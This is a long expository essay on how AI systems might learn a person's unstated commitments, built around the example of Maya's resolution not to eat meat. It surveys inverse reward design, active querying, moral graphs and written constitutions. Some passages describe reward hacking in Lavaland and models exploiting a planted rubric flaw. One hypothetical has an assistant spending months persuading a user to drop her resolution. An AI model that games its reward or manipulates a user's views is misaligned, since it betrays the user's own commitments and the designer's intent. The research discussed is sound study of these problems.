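| The guest's manners | She takes one of two apples but leaves the last one | She was less hungry the second time |
| A lifelong vegetarian's principle | She refuses meat at any discount | Meat disgusts her |
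| A smoker's resolution | He throws away his cigarettes | His new landlord bans smoking |
| Maya's resolution | She orders less meat when she orders early | She wants a heavier lunch once she is hungry |

Other commitments don't show in a person's choices. If Maya hated the taste of meat, she would order the same lunches with or without her resolution. If she gave in at every lunch and never took precautions, her choices would look like those of someone who had never made the resolution. And some commitments apply to situations the person hasn't faced yet. Nobody who watched Richard Dudgeon's everyday choices could have learned that he would be ready to hang in another man's place, and he might not have known it himself.

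## Can inverse reward design recover a commitment the designer left out?

Someone who writes a reward function for an assistant may have commitments that don't show in her choices, and she may forget to write them down. Inverse reward design treats the function she wrote as evidence about the one she meant. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) introduced the method. In its main example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to cross lawns and dirt paths, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and keeping off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her function doesn't penalise it, and the robot drives into lava when it comes across some.

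The function she wrote is the proxy reward. The true reward is the one she meant, which penalises lava. She tested the proxy in a training environment without lava, where the true reward would have made the robot behave the same way. A robot that knows this should realise that she could have meant either reward.

### How a written reward function becomes evidence

The method assumes that reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let w be the weights in the true reward and w̃ the weights in the proxy. Let φ̃ be the average total of each feature that the robot collects when it follows the proxy in the training environment. Then w·φ̃ measures how good that behaviour is by the standard of the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer writes a proxy with probability

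P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

This is the Boltzmann formula again, except that the designer is now choosing a whole reward function. She is more likely to write a proxy if it produces good behaviour in training, and β represents how reliably she does so. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, or the probability the system gave to w before it saw the proxy. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ̃) over all the proxies the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(w) compares how well this proxy does under w with how well the alternatives do. Without that division, a true reward that gave 1,000 points to every possible route would look like an excellent explanation of any proxy.

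If the training environment contains no lava, the robot's lava total is zero under every proxy. The lava weight is then always multiplied by zero, so it doesn't affect the result, and the robot's beliefs about lava don't change.

Z(w) is hard to calculate because the system has to work out how the robot would behave under every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One uses a limited sample of proxies. The other runs the proxy in the training environment, treats the resulting behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and applies inverse reinforcement learning. Even in the exact formula, the proxy matters only through the behaviour it produces in training, so the method has the same difficulty as other attempts to infer what someone wants from behaviour.

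### Planning for the worst case

A robot that is uncertain about lava won't necessarily avoid it. If it maximises expected reward, it acts as though the average of the possible weights were correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a sample of weights from the robot's beliefs and have it choose the route that does best under the worst of them:

maximise over routes ξ: min over sampled w of w·φ(ξ)

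The robot can use one worst case for the whole route or a separate one for each step. In preliminary tests, using a separate one for each step was substantially more robust. The paper suggests that this is because no single sample then has to contain the worst case for every type of terrain.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose a robot has two options, and its engineers measure features so that every feature of the second option is zero. The second option then scores zero under all weights, so the robot will choose it unless the first option is better under every sampled weight. If the engineers set the first option to zero instead, the robot will favour that one.

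"Inverse Reward Design" compares three reference points: the robot's starting position, the features it would typically collect in training, and the other routes available to it. The training features worked best, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps. According to the paper, the right choice probably depends on the situation.

### What happened in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated grid maps called Lavaland. Apart from the target, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test maps was lava. There were four versions:

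| Version | What the robot detects | What changes in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Side effects | A label for each type of terrain, including lava | Lava appears for the first time |
| Reward hacking | Labels from two sensors that always agree in training | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers for each square, with no label for lava | Lava produces unfamiliar numbers |
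| Classifier | A guess that each square is dirt, grass or target | The classifier has to give lava one of these labels |

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in a reward function to score well without doing what the designer wanted. For comparison, another robot simply maximised the proxy reward. The researchers measured how often each robot touched lava.

Inverse reward design did substantially better than the literal robot. It worked about as well with raw observations as with labels, so the robot could avoid lava without being given a lava feature. Both robots did much worse with the classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as the target. The researchers plot the results without stating the rates, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

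The experiments didn't involve real designers. In the first two versions the researchers picked the proxy at random, and in the other two they wrote it themselves. Their measure counts only contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. Because lava was the only new terrain and was always bad, the tests can't distinguish a robot that has worked out that lava is harmful from one that avoids anything new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid new things that are good, such as "a giant pot of gold".

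### Three ways to forget about meat

Suppose Maya writes the reward function for her lunch assistant herself. She gives weights to things like price, spiciness and how filling a dish is, but doesn't mention meat. She tries it on a few menus, accepts what it orders, and lets it start ordering from ordinary restaurants.

One day the menu has a meat dish that scores 5 on the features she weighted and a vegetable dish that scores 3. If the assistant has a meat feature, it initially thinks that the true weight could be −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability. What it orders depends on what happened when she tested it:

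| What happened in testing | Belief about the weight on meat | Expected-value planner | Worst-case planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The menus had no meat | −10, 0 or +10, equally likely | Meat | Vegetables |
| The menus had meat and the assistant ordered it | Almost certainly 0 or +10 | Meat | Meat |
| The assistant had no feature for meat | None | Meat | Meat |

Suppose she tested it on menus from a vegetarian café. The weight on meat made no difference there, so the assistant's beliefs about it haven't changed. The average weight is 0, so an expected-value planner scores the meat dish 5 and the vegetable dish 3, and orders meat. A worst-case planner uses a weight of −10, scores the meat dish 5 − 10 = −5, and orders vegetables.

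The second planner keeps Maya's resolution only because of its prior and its reference point. If the engineers had allowed weights of −1, 0 and +1, the meat dish would score 4 at worst, and the assistant would order it. If they had treated meat as the normal case and its absence as the new feature, the meat dish would score 5 under every weight and the vegetable dish would score −7 at worst, so the assistant would order meat. Using the café menus as the reference point avoids this.

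The assistant is just as wary of unfamiliar ingredients that are harmless. If the café never served okra, and the assistant has the same prior about okra as about meat, it will order the familiar dish that scores 3 over an okra curry that scores 5. If the vegetable dish on the new menu contains okra, its worst score is 3 − 10 = −7, while the meat dish's is still −5, so the worst-case planner orders the meat. It has no more reason to avoid meat than okra, because it has learned nothing about Maya's resolution.

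Suppose she tested the assistant on a menu with the same two dishes as the new one, it ordered the meat, and she left the function as it was, perhaps because she was hungry or didn't check every order. Suppose also that β = 1, and that half of the functions she could have written would order the meat and half the vegetables. She would then have a 1/(1 + e⁸), or about 0.03%, chance of writing a function that orders meat if the true weight were −10. The chance would be 88% if the weight were 0 and nearly 100% if it were +10. The probability that the weight is −10 therefore falls from one in three to about 1 in 5,600. A worst-case planner that sampled 100 weights would have about a 98% chance of not drawing −10, in which case it would order the meat.

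Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people interpret language. If someone says some of the apples are red, we usually infer that the others aren't, because otherwise she would have said they all were. Similarly, the assistant infers that if Maya had wanted to avoid meat, she would have written a different function after seeing it order some. This is reasonable if the designer is careful, but it means the assistant treats a lapse during testing as evidence against the resolution. A lower β would make the assistant less sure, but it would also learn less from everything else Maya wrote. With β = 0.1, the probability of −10 would still be 19%. The method allows for random mistakes, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic ones to future work.

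In the last row of the table, the assistant has no feature for meat. It might record only price, spiciness, protein and how filling a dish is, so it can't distinguish a chicken curry from a tofu curry with the same values. However well it knows the weights on those four features, it has no uncertainty about meat, so worst-case planning can't help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes something close to the true reward.

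The raw-observation version of Lavaland offers a partial solution. An assistant that read full ingredient lists might notice that chicken was unfamiliar even if nobody had defined a meat feature. But this wouldn't help with a promise that isn't recorded in anything the assistant can observe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, defines reward so that an outcome is equally good however it came about. Such a reward function can leave out Ruth's promise in the same way as a Markov one.

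The method does better if the test menus contain meat and the vegetable dish scores higher. Suppose the vegetable dish scored 5 and the meat dish 3, and Maya accepted the vegetables. She is then very unlikely to love meat. The probabilities of weights of −10 and 0 become 53% and 47%, and the average weight is about −5.3. Given the original two dishes, even an expected-value planner now orders vegetables. However, the method still can't distinguish a resolution not to eat meat from indifference.

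### Better tests and better questions

Several researchers have since tried to get more information out of designers. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) had people write a separate reward function for each environment, then inferred one true reward that could explain them all. They tested this method with 30 people on grid maps and 60 on a simulated robot arm. Compared with writing a single function for all the environments, the method took 51% less time on average, and the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible behaviour in new environments was 70% smaller.

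This might help Maya remember her resolution, because she could think about a steakhouse menu without worrying about the café. But the participants saw the path they had to make the robot follow, so the study didn't test whether people remember everything they care about. The method also assumes that all the reward functions reflect one true reward. If Maya wrote one that refuses meat at restaurants and another that accepts her grandmother's chicken soup, the system would look for a single weight on meat that explained both, unless it also had a feature for who did the cooking.

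*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) proposes searching for environments in which the current reward function might go badly wrong and showing them to the designer, who can then revise it. These are often edge cases that simpler measures rate as easy. This seems the most direct remedy for testing only on café menus. The system could show Maya a menu with cheap roast chicken, and when she saw it order the chicken, she would add a penalty. But the system would need menus with meat on them, and she would still have to recognise the order as a mistake.

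In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the designer chooses between reward functions that the system selects. In the paper's example, the designer is a customer who would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid a night flight. She forgets to penalise night flights in her reward function, but doesn't notice because it picks a $7 direct daytime flight in testing. The system then offers her two other functions, one that would pick a $6 night flight and another an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but her choice of the second function reveals the missing penalty.

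A similar question could reveal Maya's resolution even if vegetables had won on every test menu. She might have to choose between a function that orders a good chicken dish and one that orders a mediocre curry. In simulations, asking designers to choose from small sets of functions led to better results in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions. But the simulated designers answered by the same formula the system used to interpret them, so they never had systematic lapses. Mindermann and colleagues also note that the system can't learn the weight of a feature missing from the training environment.

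*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addresses this with a system that plans cautiously and continues to ask questions after it meets new environments. In one simulation, a robot encountered six batches of five environments, with each new batch adding features absent from the earlier ones. It reached the best possible performance after about 40 answers, compared with at most 30 when every feature was present from the start. Maya's assistant could similarly order vegetables the first time it saw meat, then ask her about the meat.

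But the robot already had a weight for every feature, including those it hadn't encountered, so this doesn't help an assistant that has no feature for meat. The simulated answers also came from a known true reward. Liampas found that the cautious robot gave up a lot of reward while it was still unsure, and uses the term "blindness to success" for the tendency to ignore goals for the sake of certainty. An assistant with this problem might order plain rice until Maya had answered enough questions.

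### When her words and her orders disagree

These methods all assume that there is one true reward to find. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes a woman who says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. One method could infer from what she says that she wants toast, and another could infer from her choices that she wants cake. At least one must be wrong, but it isn't clear which. She might want to eat healthily but have moments of weakness, or she might have mentioned the toast to impress her friends.

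Multiplying the two sets of probabilities, as Bayes' rule normally requires, works badly here because each set gives almost no probability to the reward functions that are likely under the other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead simulate a mixture of behaviour, some aimed at toast and the rest at cake, and infer a single reward function that would explain the mixture. They repeat this with different proportions to get a range of reward functions. The average behaviour under each one is a blend of the two original behaviours, so its true reward is never lower than that of the worse original.

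In a simulated kitchen where flour could become dough and dough could become either toast or cake, the ideal was to make the dough and then stop, because making either one would rule out the other. The paper's method came closer to this than simpler methods did, though it occasionally did nothing at all. An assistant could similarly reserve Maya a table at a restaurant that serves both meat and vegetables, and let her choose the dish.

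Blending works well for many ordinary preferences. In another example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, a woman says she wants the shortest flight but has usually booked cheap ones. If her options range from a nine-hour flight for $1 to a one-hour flight for $9, a five-hour flight for $2 might suit her. Blending works much worse for Maya. If the assistant compromised between her resolution and her usual orders by ordering meat at every other lunch, it would still break her resolution. Krasheninnikov and colleagues deliberately leave open which source is right, so their method can detect the conflict but can't determine whether her resolution has more authority than her appetite.

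### Could the system infer how Maya ranks her own rankings?

A system could try to infer Maya's higher-order ranking instead of a single true reward. Mindermann and colleagues ask the designer to choose between reward functions, and enough questions about pairs can produce a complete ranking of them. That ranking depends only on the behaviour the functions produce in the training environment, so it can differ from Maya's. On the café's menus, a function based on her tastes and one based on her principle might both lead the system to order the curry. The method would then rank them equally, although she thinks it is better to be guided by the principle.

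To infer her higher-order ranking, the system would need to model which of her orderings she uses when she writes a reward function. Call her higher-order ranking H and the orderings she might use k. The likelihood becomes:

P(w̃ | H) = Σₖ P(she writes from k | H) × P(w̃ | k)

Inverse reward design supplies the last term. The term before it is new, and the result depends heavily on it. Suppose Maya writes a function that orders the wrap. Functions written from taste order the wrap 95% of the time, and functions written from principle order it 5% of the time. If she always writes from the ordering she ranks highest, her function is 19 times as probable when that ordering is taste as when it is principle. If she always writes from taste, however she ranks it, her function is no evidence about her higher-order ranking.

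People may write reward functions from the ordering they endorse. Maya can write hers in the morning, before she smells the grill, and she has to think about what she wants in general. An engineer who writes it for her may instead be trying to reproduce what customers usually order, and may do it badly. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which studied 11 practitioners choosing reward functions to suit someone else's preferences, cites earlier evidence that practitioners struggle with this task even in a small simulated world.

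Even if the system knew that Maya wrote the reward function from her highest-ranked ordering, it would learn little about the rest of her ranking. There are 720 ways to rank the six possible orderings of the three lunches. The system might learn from one reward function that she puts principle first, but it couldn't learn that she thinks sympathy is better than taste alone.

### Can language models repair written instructions?

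Developers now often describe what they want from a language model in words, for example with a rubric that lists the qualities of a good answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) similarly treats a written rubric as a single estimate of the criteria its author intended, and suggests training a model against several plausible versions. If Maya asked for "a filling lunch under £8", a system could consider several longer lists of what she might mean. This would protect her resolution only if one of the lists excluded meat and the system gave that list enough weight.

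Other researchers have applied the cautious part of the method to reward models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) reports that training against pessimistic combinations of several reward models reduces reward hacking. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds the pessimism into a single reward model, making it less likely to overrate answers that people wouldn't like. These methods help when people's ratings are ambiguous, but several reward models could all learn to reward flattery because raters like it, much as Maya's assistant becomes confident about meat after she accepts a meat order.

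Some related work doesn't try to recover what the designer meant. *RDA* (2026) looks for a reward function whose behaviour best matches an instruction, so it doesn't try to recover commitments missing from that instruction. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) uses inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the reward behind a trained language model's behaviour, and *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) describes such rewards in ordinary language. A developer reading that description could notice that a commitment was missing, but would have to know what to look for.

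Gallego (2025) comes closer to inverse reward design in *Specification Self-Correction*, which has language models revise flawed instructions to fit what the user meant. He gave five models creative writing rubrics, each with a hidden note promising the maximum score to any text containing a particular word. Each model wrote a response, explained why it was good under the rubric, rewrote the rubric, and responded again using the new version. The share of responses containing the word fell from 59% to 3%. Just telling the models not to exploit the rubric reduced the share to about 42%.

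This shows that language models can often recognise an instruction that doesn't fit the rest of a document. A forgotten commitment is harder to recover, because nothing in the document looks out of place. A model could add what people usually want, but most people who ask for a filling lunch haven't given up meat, so it would miss the commitment of someone who has.

The same ability could make a model remove a commitment that someone did write down. In Gallego's coding experiment, the planted flaw was a note in a configuration file that led the models to end every text with a question to the user. Gallego knew this was a flaw because he had put it there. But a user might want those questions, and a model that saw only the file would have to guess whether the note was a mistake. If Maya's instructions asked for the tastiest and most filling lunch but added that it must never contain gelatine,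 a model might take the gelatine rule for a mistake and delete it.

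## Can a system learn commitments by asking people about them?

Maya can tell her assistant in one sentence that she has given up meat, which it couldn't learn from her 30 orders or from the reward function she wrote. She can also explain why and say whether her grandmother's soup is an exception. But the assistant still has to decide how to record her answer, and it might treat it as just another taste or as a rule that she can never change.

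A method that learns commitments by asking should record a person's commitments separately from her tastes. It should base them on something she would stand by, not on the system's own suggestions. It should also settle when each should prevail if a commitment and a choice conflict.

### Adding everything into one function

Stuart Armstrong, who had shown with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want, published a plan in 2019 for building a single utility function out of a person's preferences and meta-preferences. His plan starts with "partial preferences", each of which compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. A person isn't thinking about most of these at any given moment, so the system has to ask. Armstrong allows only short hypothetical questions, because a long conversation could create preferences that the person didn't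 have before.

The system also estimates how strongly she holds each preference. It groups similar ones, extends them to situations she hasn't considered, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. Her meta-preferences then raise or lower the weights. Suppose her appetite counts in favour of a meat lunch, her concern for animals counts against it, and she wants the concern to matter more and the appetite less. With some invented weights, the result depends on how strongly she wants this:

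| Meta-preference | Appetite for meat | Concern for animals | Total for a meat lunch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Weak (shifts each weight by 10%) | 4.5 | 3.3 | +1.2 |
| Strong (shifts each weight by 50%) | 2.5 | 4.5 | −2 |

In his earlier model, *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong let higher-order preferences override all lower ones, so even the weak higher-order preference would have ruled out the meat. This rule failed in a case much like that of the guest and the last apple. Someone might not want her choices to depend on options she doesn't take, but still choose the second-largest slice of cake out of politeness. To make the model favor politeness, Armstrong had to add a third level of preference that overrides the second.

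In the later plan, Armstrong suggested using a smoothed version of the minimum, instead of a sum, for preferences about what kind of person to be. This might suit commitments better, because a high score on one preference can't make up for a low score on another if the lower score decides. Suppose roast duck scores 19 for taste and 1 for being someone who doesn't eat meat, while a curry scores 7 and 8. The duck has the higher sum, 20 to 15, but the curry has the higher minimum, 7 to 1.

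The plan treats meta-preferences separately in its intermediate steps but ends with a single utility function. Armstrong wants a utility function because it is easy to apply in new situations and unlikely to change if an AI system modifies itself. But people revise their resolutions and release one another from promises, and the function can allow for these changes only if the information used to build it covered them.

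Critics of the plan also object that some people are confident in their meta-preferences without understanding what they imply. For example, a man might insist that one simple moral principle should govern everything he wants. He has never worked out what follows from it, and would be horrified to learn that it requires him to neglect his friends. The plan gives his meta-preference a large weight because he is so sure of it, even though he is sure only because he hasn't thought about it.

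Armstrong replied that he would give more weight to ordinary preferences in such cases, and accepted that he still had to work out how to avoid ignorant but confident meta-preferences. He also expects a person's other preferences to prevent the worst results, since the man's affection for his friends goes into the function too. This seems reasonable, but somebody has to decide which meta-preferences are ignorant, and the man would deny that his is.

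### What do people look for when they choose?

Another approach is to ask people what they pay attention to before they choose. *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021) gives the example of someone making a witty remark to colleagues. He picked that remark over others, but he had already made a bigger choice to look for witty things to say. Edelman calls this an attentional policy, and thinks such policies reveal more about people than their final choices do.

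Edelman counts these policies as values only when they are constitutive rather than instrumental. A driver's policy of watching the road is instrumental because she follows it to avoid crashing. Someone who decides to be more honest with friends may come to see honesty as part of what a good friendship is, which makes the policy constitutive. To tell the two kinds apart, an interviewer can ask people whether they would be glad to have a clone follow the policy for them. The driver probably would, but the person trying to be honest probably wouldn't want a clone to have those conversations with her friends.

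Maya's resolution might not count as a value by this test. She looks for meatless dishes so that fewer animals suffer, and she might stop if she learned that her lunches made no difference to any animal, in which case her resolution would be instrumental by Edelman's test. The same may be true of Ruth's carrying her neighbour's boxes, since she would be delighted to have a clone do it. Edelman also excludes standards that people try to make themselves conform to, such as dress codes, and a resolution can closely resemble one. His questions identify what people find meaningful, but people can be committed to things that they don't find meaningful.

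### Interviews, values cards and the moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, turned this idea into a procedure for deciding how a chatbot should behave. They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters used on 6 January 2021.

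GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If the participant offered a rule or a slogan, GPT-4 could ask what good thing it was meant to protect, when the participant had lived by that value, or whom they admired for it. GPT-4 turned the answers into a values card, with a title, a one-line summary and a list of things to attend to. Participants could edit their cards until they were satisfied. 97% of participants produced a card, including people who began with slogans like "Abortion is murder".

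The next step was to compare the cards. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and each participant read three and said whether the person in the story had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second. For example, the first might clarify what mattered about the second, or balance it against something else. If most participants agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

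They ranked the values using PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. A value gets more credit for beating one that has itself beaten others. Suppose people judge C wiser than A and B, and D wiser than C. C has two wins and D has one, but with PageRank's usual settings, D scores 0.41 and C scores 0.34, because D also gets credit for C's wins over A and B.

This is fairly close to Sen's idea of ranking rankings. The arrows record which standards people think are better to choose by, with gaps where people can't say which is better. When two values conflicted, the researchers looked for another that both sides considered wiser, and about 4% of the time they made no recommendation. However, the graph pools many people's judgements about how a chatbot should treat strangers, whereas Maya's higher-order ranking is about how she herself should live.

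### Did people agree, or did the stories persuade them?

The procedure took participants a median of 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented by it, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. Participants who began with ideological statements were just as likely as the others to say afterwards that their values expressed what they cared about.

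The agreement about wisdom is harder to interpret. Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write each story to make the change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that the method is susceptible to the model's biases. A good writer could probably make the opposite change look wise too. The arrows would be more convincing if participants approved of a change but rejected an equally well-written story about the reverse.

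In another test, participants were just as likely to pick values that came from other questions (38.3%) as values that came from their own question (38.2%). This suggests that the cards apply beyond the questions that produced them. But the software had selected cards that resembled the participant's own value, so it had already removed many that would have seemed irrelevant.

Klingefjord and colleagues also hoped that the procedure would find expertise without anyone appointing experts. As more people took part, "Informed Autonomy", a value that came from a woman who had considered an abortion, rose to the top of the PageRank scores but slipped slightly in a plain vote count. This shows that the procedure can promote the view of someone with relevant experience, though a single example can't show how often it does.

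Suppose the software interviewed Maya about lunch. "I don't eat meat" is a rule, so the software would ask her what good thing the rule protects, and she might end up with a card about noticing how an animal lived. An assistant following the card could order her the free-range chicken. The interview would have accurately recorded her concern for animals but left out her resolution not to eat them, however well they lived.

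### Thick models of value

About 30 researchers, including all three who designed the moral graph, have since proposed a broader research programme in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025). They want AI systems, companies and governments to use what they call thick models of value. These are structured descriptions that separate values and social norms from tastes, fads and addictions, and record how the values and norms support one another. The moral graph is one of their examples.

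The programme handles promises better than the moral graph does. One of its suggestions is to identify norms by the practices behind them. A community accepts that people should keep promises, and the practice lets its members rely on one another. A system could therefore record what Ruth owes her neighbour without asking whether she finds carrying boxes meaningful. This helps less with Maya's resolution, because no community has to share it.

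Edelman and colleagues compare a thick model to a grammar, which restricts how people form sentences but not what they express. This is a good answer to the worry that experts will impose their own values, but it is only partly true. In the abortion study, the researchers contrast the rule "follow the word of the religious leader" with a value about finding people in the girl's life who have more wisdom and experience. A devout participant might think obedience is the point, and that the value leaves it out. If the format can't express her view, it restricts what people can say as well as how they say it.

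The proposal is also hard to test. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. *Constructive Alignment* criticizes these models for specifying what coherent values would look like without providing a way to train a system on those values.

### Writing the commitment down

The simplest way to record a commitment is to write it down in ordinary language. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, engineers give a language model a list of written principles to use in judging which of two answers is better, then train on its judgements. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list much more easily than the choices of paid raters. It also points out that when the public helps write the list, the principles most participants choose govern everyone else.

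Developers also use written documents to tell models what to do when a user's request conflicts with what she would want on reflection. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to consider a user's immediate request along with her deeper goals, her long-term wellbeing and her right to make decisions about her own life. It accepts that people will rely on Claude, provided they would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code usually just wants the code, but Claude should respond differently if she has said she wants to learn to program.

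The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec are more like a procedure. The model should generally do what the user asks, even if it can't tell how the request fits their long-term goals. If the conversation seems to conflict with those goals, the model should briefly point this out and then respect the user's decision.

If Maya orders the wrap on day 31, both documents probably lead to a reminder followed by the wrap. The outcomes may differ if she told the assistant in January never to order her meat, even if she later asked for it. Under the Model Spec, a user's later instruction normally replaces an earlier one, so her lunchtime order would cancel the rule. Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgement, which could help Maya keep her resolution but makes it harder for her to predict what Claude will do.

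A model won't necessarily follow a written document. In 2025, Jifan Zhang and colleagues gave twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI scenarios in which two legitimate principles conflict. The models' responses differed significantly in more than 70,000 cases. OpenAI's models were much more likely to violate the company's Model Spec in the scenarios where they disagreed most with one another. The models judging compliance sometimes disagreed because the spec's text was ambiguous. The scenarios covered conflicts between principles in general. To test whether an assistant respects a person's resolutions, researchers would have to tell it about one, wait a few weeks, and then ask for something that would break the resolution.

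Edelman and colleagues think ambiguity is the main weakness of written principles. Suppose a model is told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers helps him pass, refusing helps him learn, and explaining the concepts does a bit of both. If the developer adds "but be safe" after something goes wrong, nobody can predict how the two instructions will interact in other cases.

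This is a bigger problem for "be helpful" than for "Maya doesn't eat meat". Her sentence leaves some questions open, such as whether it covers gelatine, but she can answer them when they come up. She can also write down how firmly the assistant should hold her to it, and cross it out if she changes her mind. Plain text seems the best of these methods for recording a personal commitment, as long as she writes it and the model follows it.

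### Principles that come from choices again

Inverse constitutional AI derives written principles from people's choices. It gives a language model pairs of responses, along with which one people picked, and the model writes principles that would explain the picks. In a version described in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), each principle has at most 20 words and starts with "Select the response that". A later step shows the model which picks a principle matches and which it doesn't. The model then adds conditions or exceptions that correct the mismatches while preserving the matches.

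For Maya's 30 orders, the method might begin with "Select the lunch that contains meat", which fits 24 of them. If most of her meatless orders came early in the morning, it might add "unless she orders before ten o'clock", so that the rule fits nearly all 30. Someone who read the rule might think it was a principle Maya lived by, but a description of her picks doesn't show why she made them.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) tries to fill this gap by using people's reasons for their picks and their statements about what they value in AI. Participants preferred the resulting constitution to one based on the picks alone, both for themselves and for governing AI more widely. But when they judged the principles one at a time, they showed no significant preference for either set, and the two sets differed significantly on only one of seven other measures.

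So reasons may produce a better collection of principles without making each principle much better. Factuality, for example, was important when people chose between whole constitutions, but ranked only 10th of the 20 principles when people scored them separately. The study also asked which principles people liked, but Maya could like a principle about kindness to animals without having resolved to act on it.

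### What if people don't mean what they say?

People readily agree with principles they have never thought about. The political scientist Philip Converse made this point about voters in 1964, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies it to constitutions for AI. Most people will agree that AI should "respect autonomy", but some may have no settled view. They may also respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". The paper suggests asking about such pairs to see whether people endorse both versions equally.

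This is a serious problem for surveys about abstract principles. It is less serious for Maya, who made her resolution before anybody asked and can explain what it forbids. She could still be insincere, perhaps because a vegetarian friend was watching when she set up the assistant. Edelman suggests a check. Someone who really tries to be open with people should be able to list recent opportunities to be open, including some they didn't take. Maya could describe the menus on which she looked for something without meat, even if she ended up ordering the wrap. This is a good test for someone who often lapses, because it doesn't treat every lapse as evidence of insincerity.

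Edelman admits that his method requires more introspection and eloquence than a record of purchases does. A person who can't explain her resolution may hold it just as firmly. He also admits that the answers are much harder to verify.

A harder problem is that asking someone about a commitment may create it. *Constructive Alignment* notes that people give different answers depending on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Participants in the moral graph study said they came away with a better idea of what was important to them. They may have discovered something about themselves, or they may have accepted a flattering description that GPT-4 suggested. Edelman and colleagues make a similar point about long conversations with AI systems, in which it becomes hard to separate what a user would have said unprompted from what the model proposed.

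But a commitment can be genuine even if someone first makes it during the conversation. If Ruth's neighbour asks for help and Ruth promises it on the spot, the promise is binding. Maya could likewise resolve to give up fish while the assistant is asking her about meat. When she made the resolution matters less than who came up with the idea and whether she still accepts it afterwards. The assistant could record her own words separately from its suggestions, then ask again a week later in different words. If she has forgotten the idea by then, she probably never resolved to do it.

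### Serving a commitment, or changing it

A system that talks to people for months can affect what they are committed to. Suppose an assistant can either order Maya curry and leave her views alone, or spend six months gently persuading her that her resolution is silly and then order duck. These are invented scores for a typical lunch after June:

| What the assistant does | By her view in January | By her view in June |
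| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders curry and leaves her views alone | 5 | 5 |
| Changes her views, then orders duck | −5 | 8 |

If her view in January counts, the first policy is better. If her view at the time of eating counts, the second is.

Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this problem in 2024 using a model in which a person's reward function is part of the state, so the system's actions can change it. *Constructive Alignment* summarises their finding that existing methods give priority to people's responses at different times. A system that learns from demonstrations prioritises what people wanted early on, one that learns from human feedback prioritises what they think after they have seen the result, and a typical recommender prioritises what engages them now. None of these methods comes with a justification for the time it prioritises.

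Carroll and colleagues considered a cautious rule that accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by each of the person's possible reward functions. This rules out the duck, which is wrong by Maya's January view. But doing nothing always passes, so a system that followed the rule would often do nothing. The rule would also exclude some good influences. The father who resolved never to speak to his son might reconsider after a conversation, but the rule would reject that conversation because any reconciliation is a mistake by his original view.

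*Constructive Alignment* proposes limits on how a system may change people. One limits the conflict between what a person wants now and her longer-term commitments, and another requires that she endorse the result when she looks back on it. Neither would protect Maya's resolution by itself. The assistant could remove the conflict by helping her to like curry, but it could also talk her out of her principle, and she would then approve when she looked back.

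A limit on the total amount of influence does more. Let θₜ stand for Maya's preferences at time t, π for the assistant's policy and π₀ for a baseline, such as an assistant that takes orders without comment. If d measures the distance between two sets of preferences, the limit is:

Σₜ d(average θₜ under π, average θₜ under π₀) ≤ B

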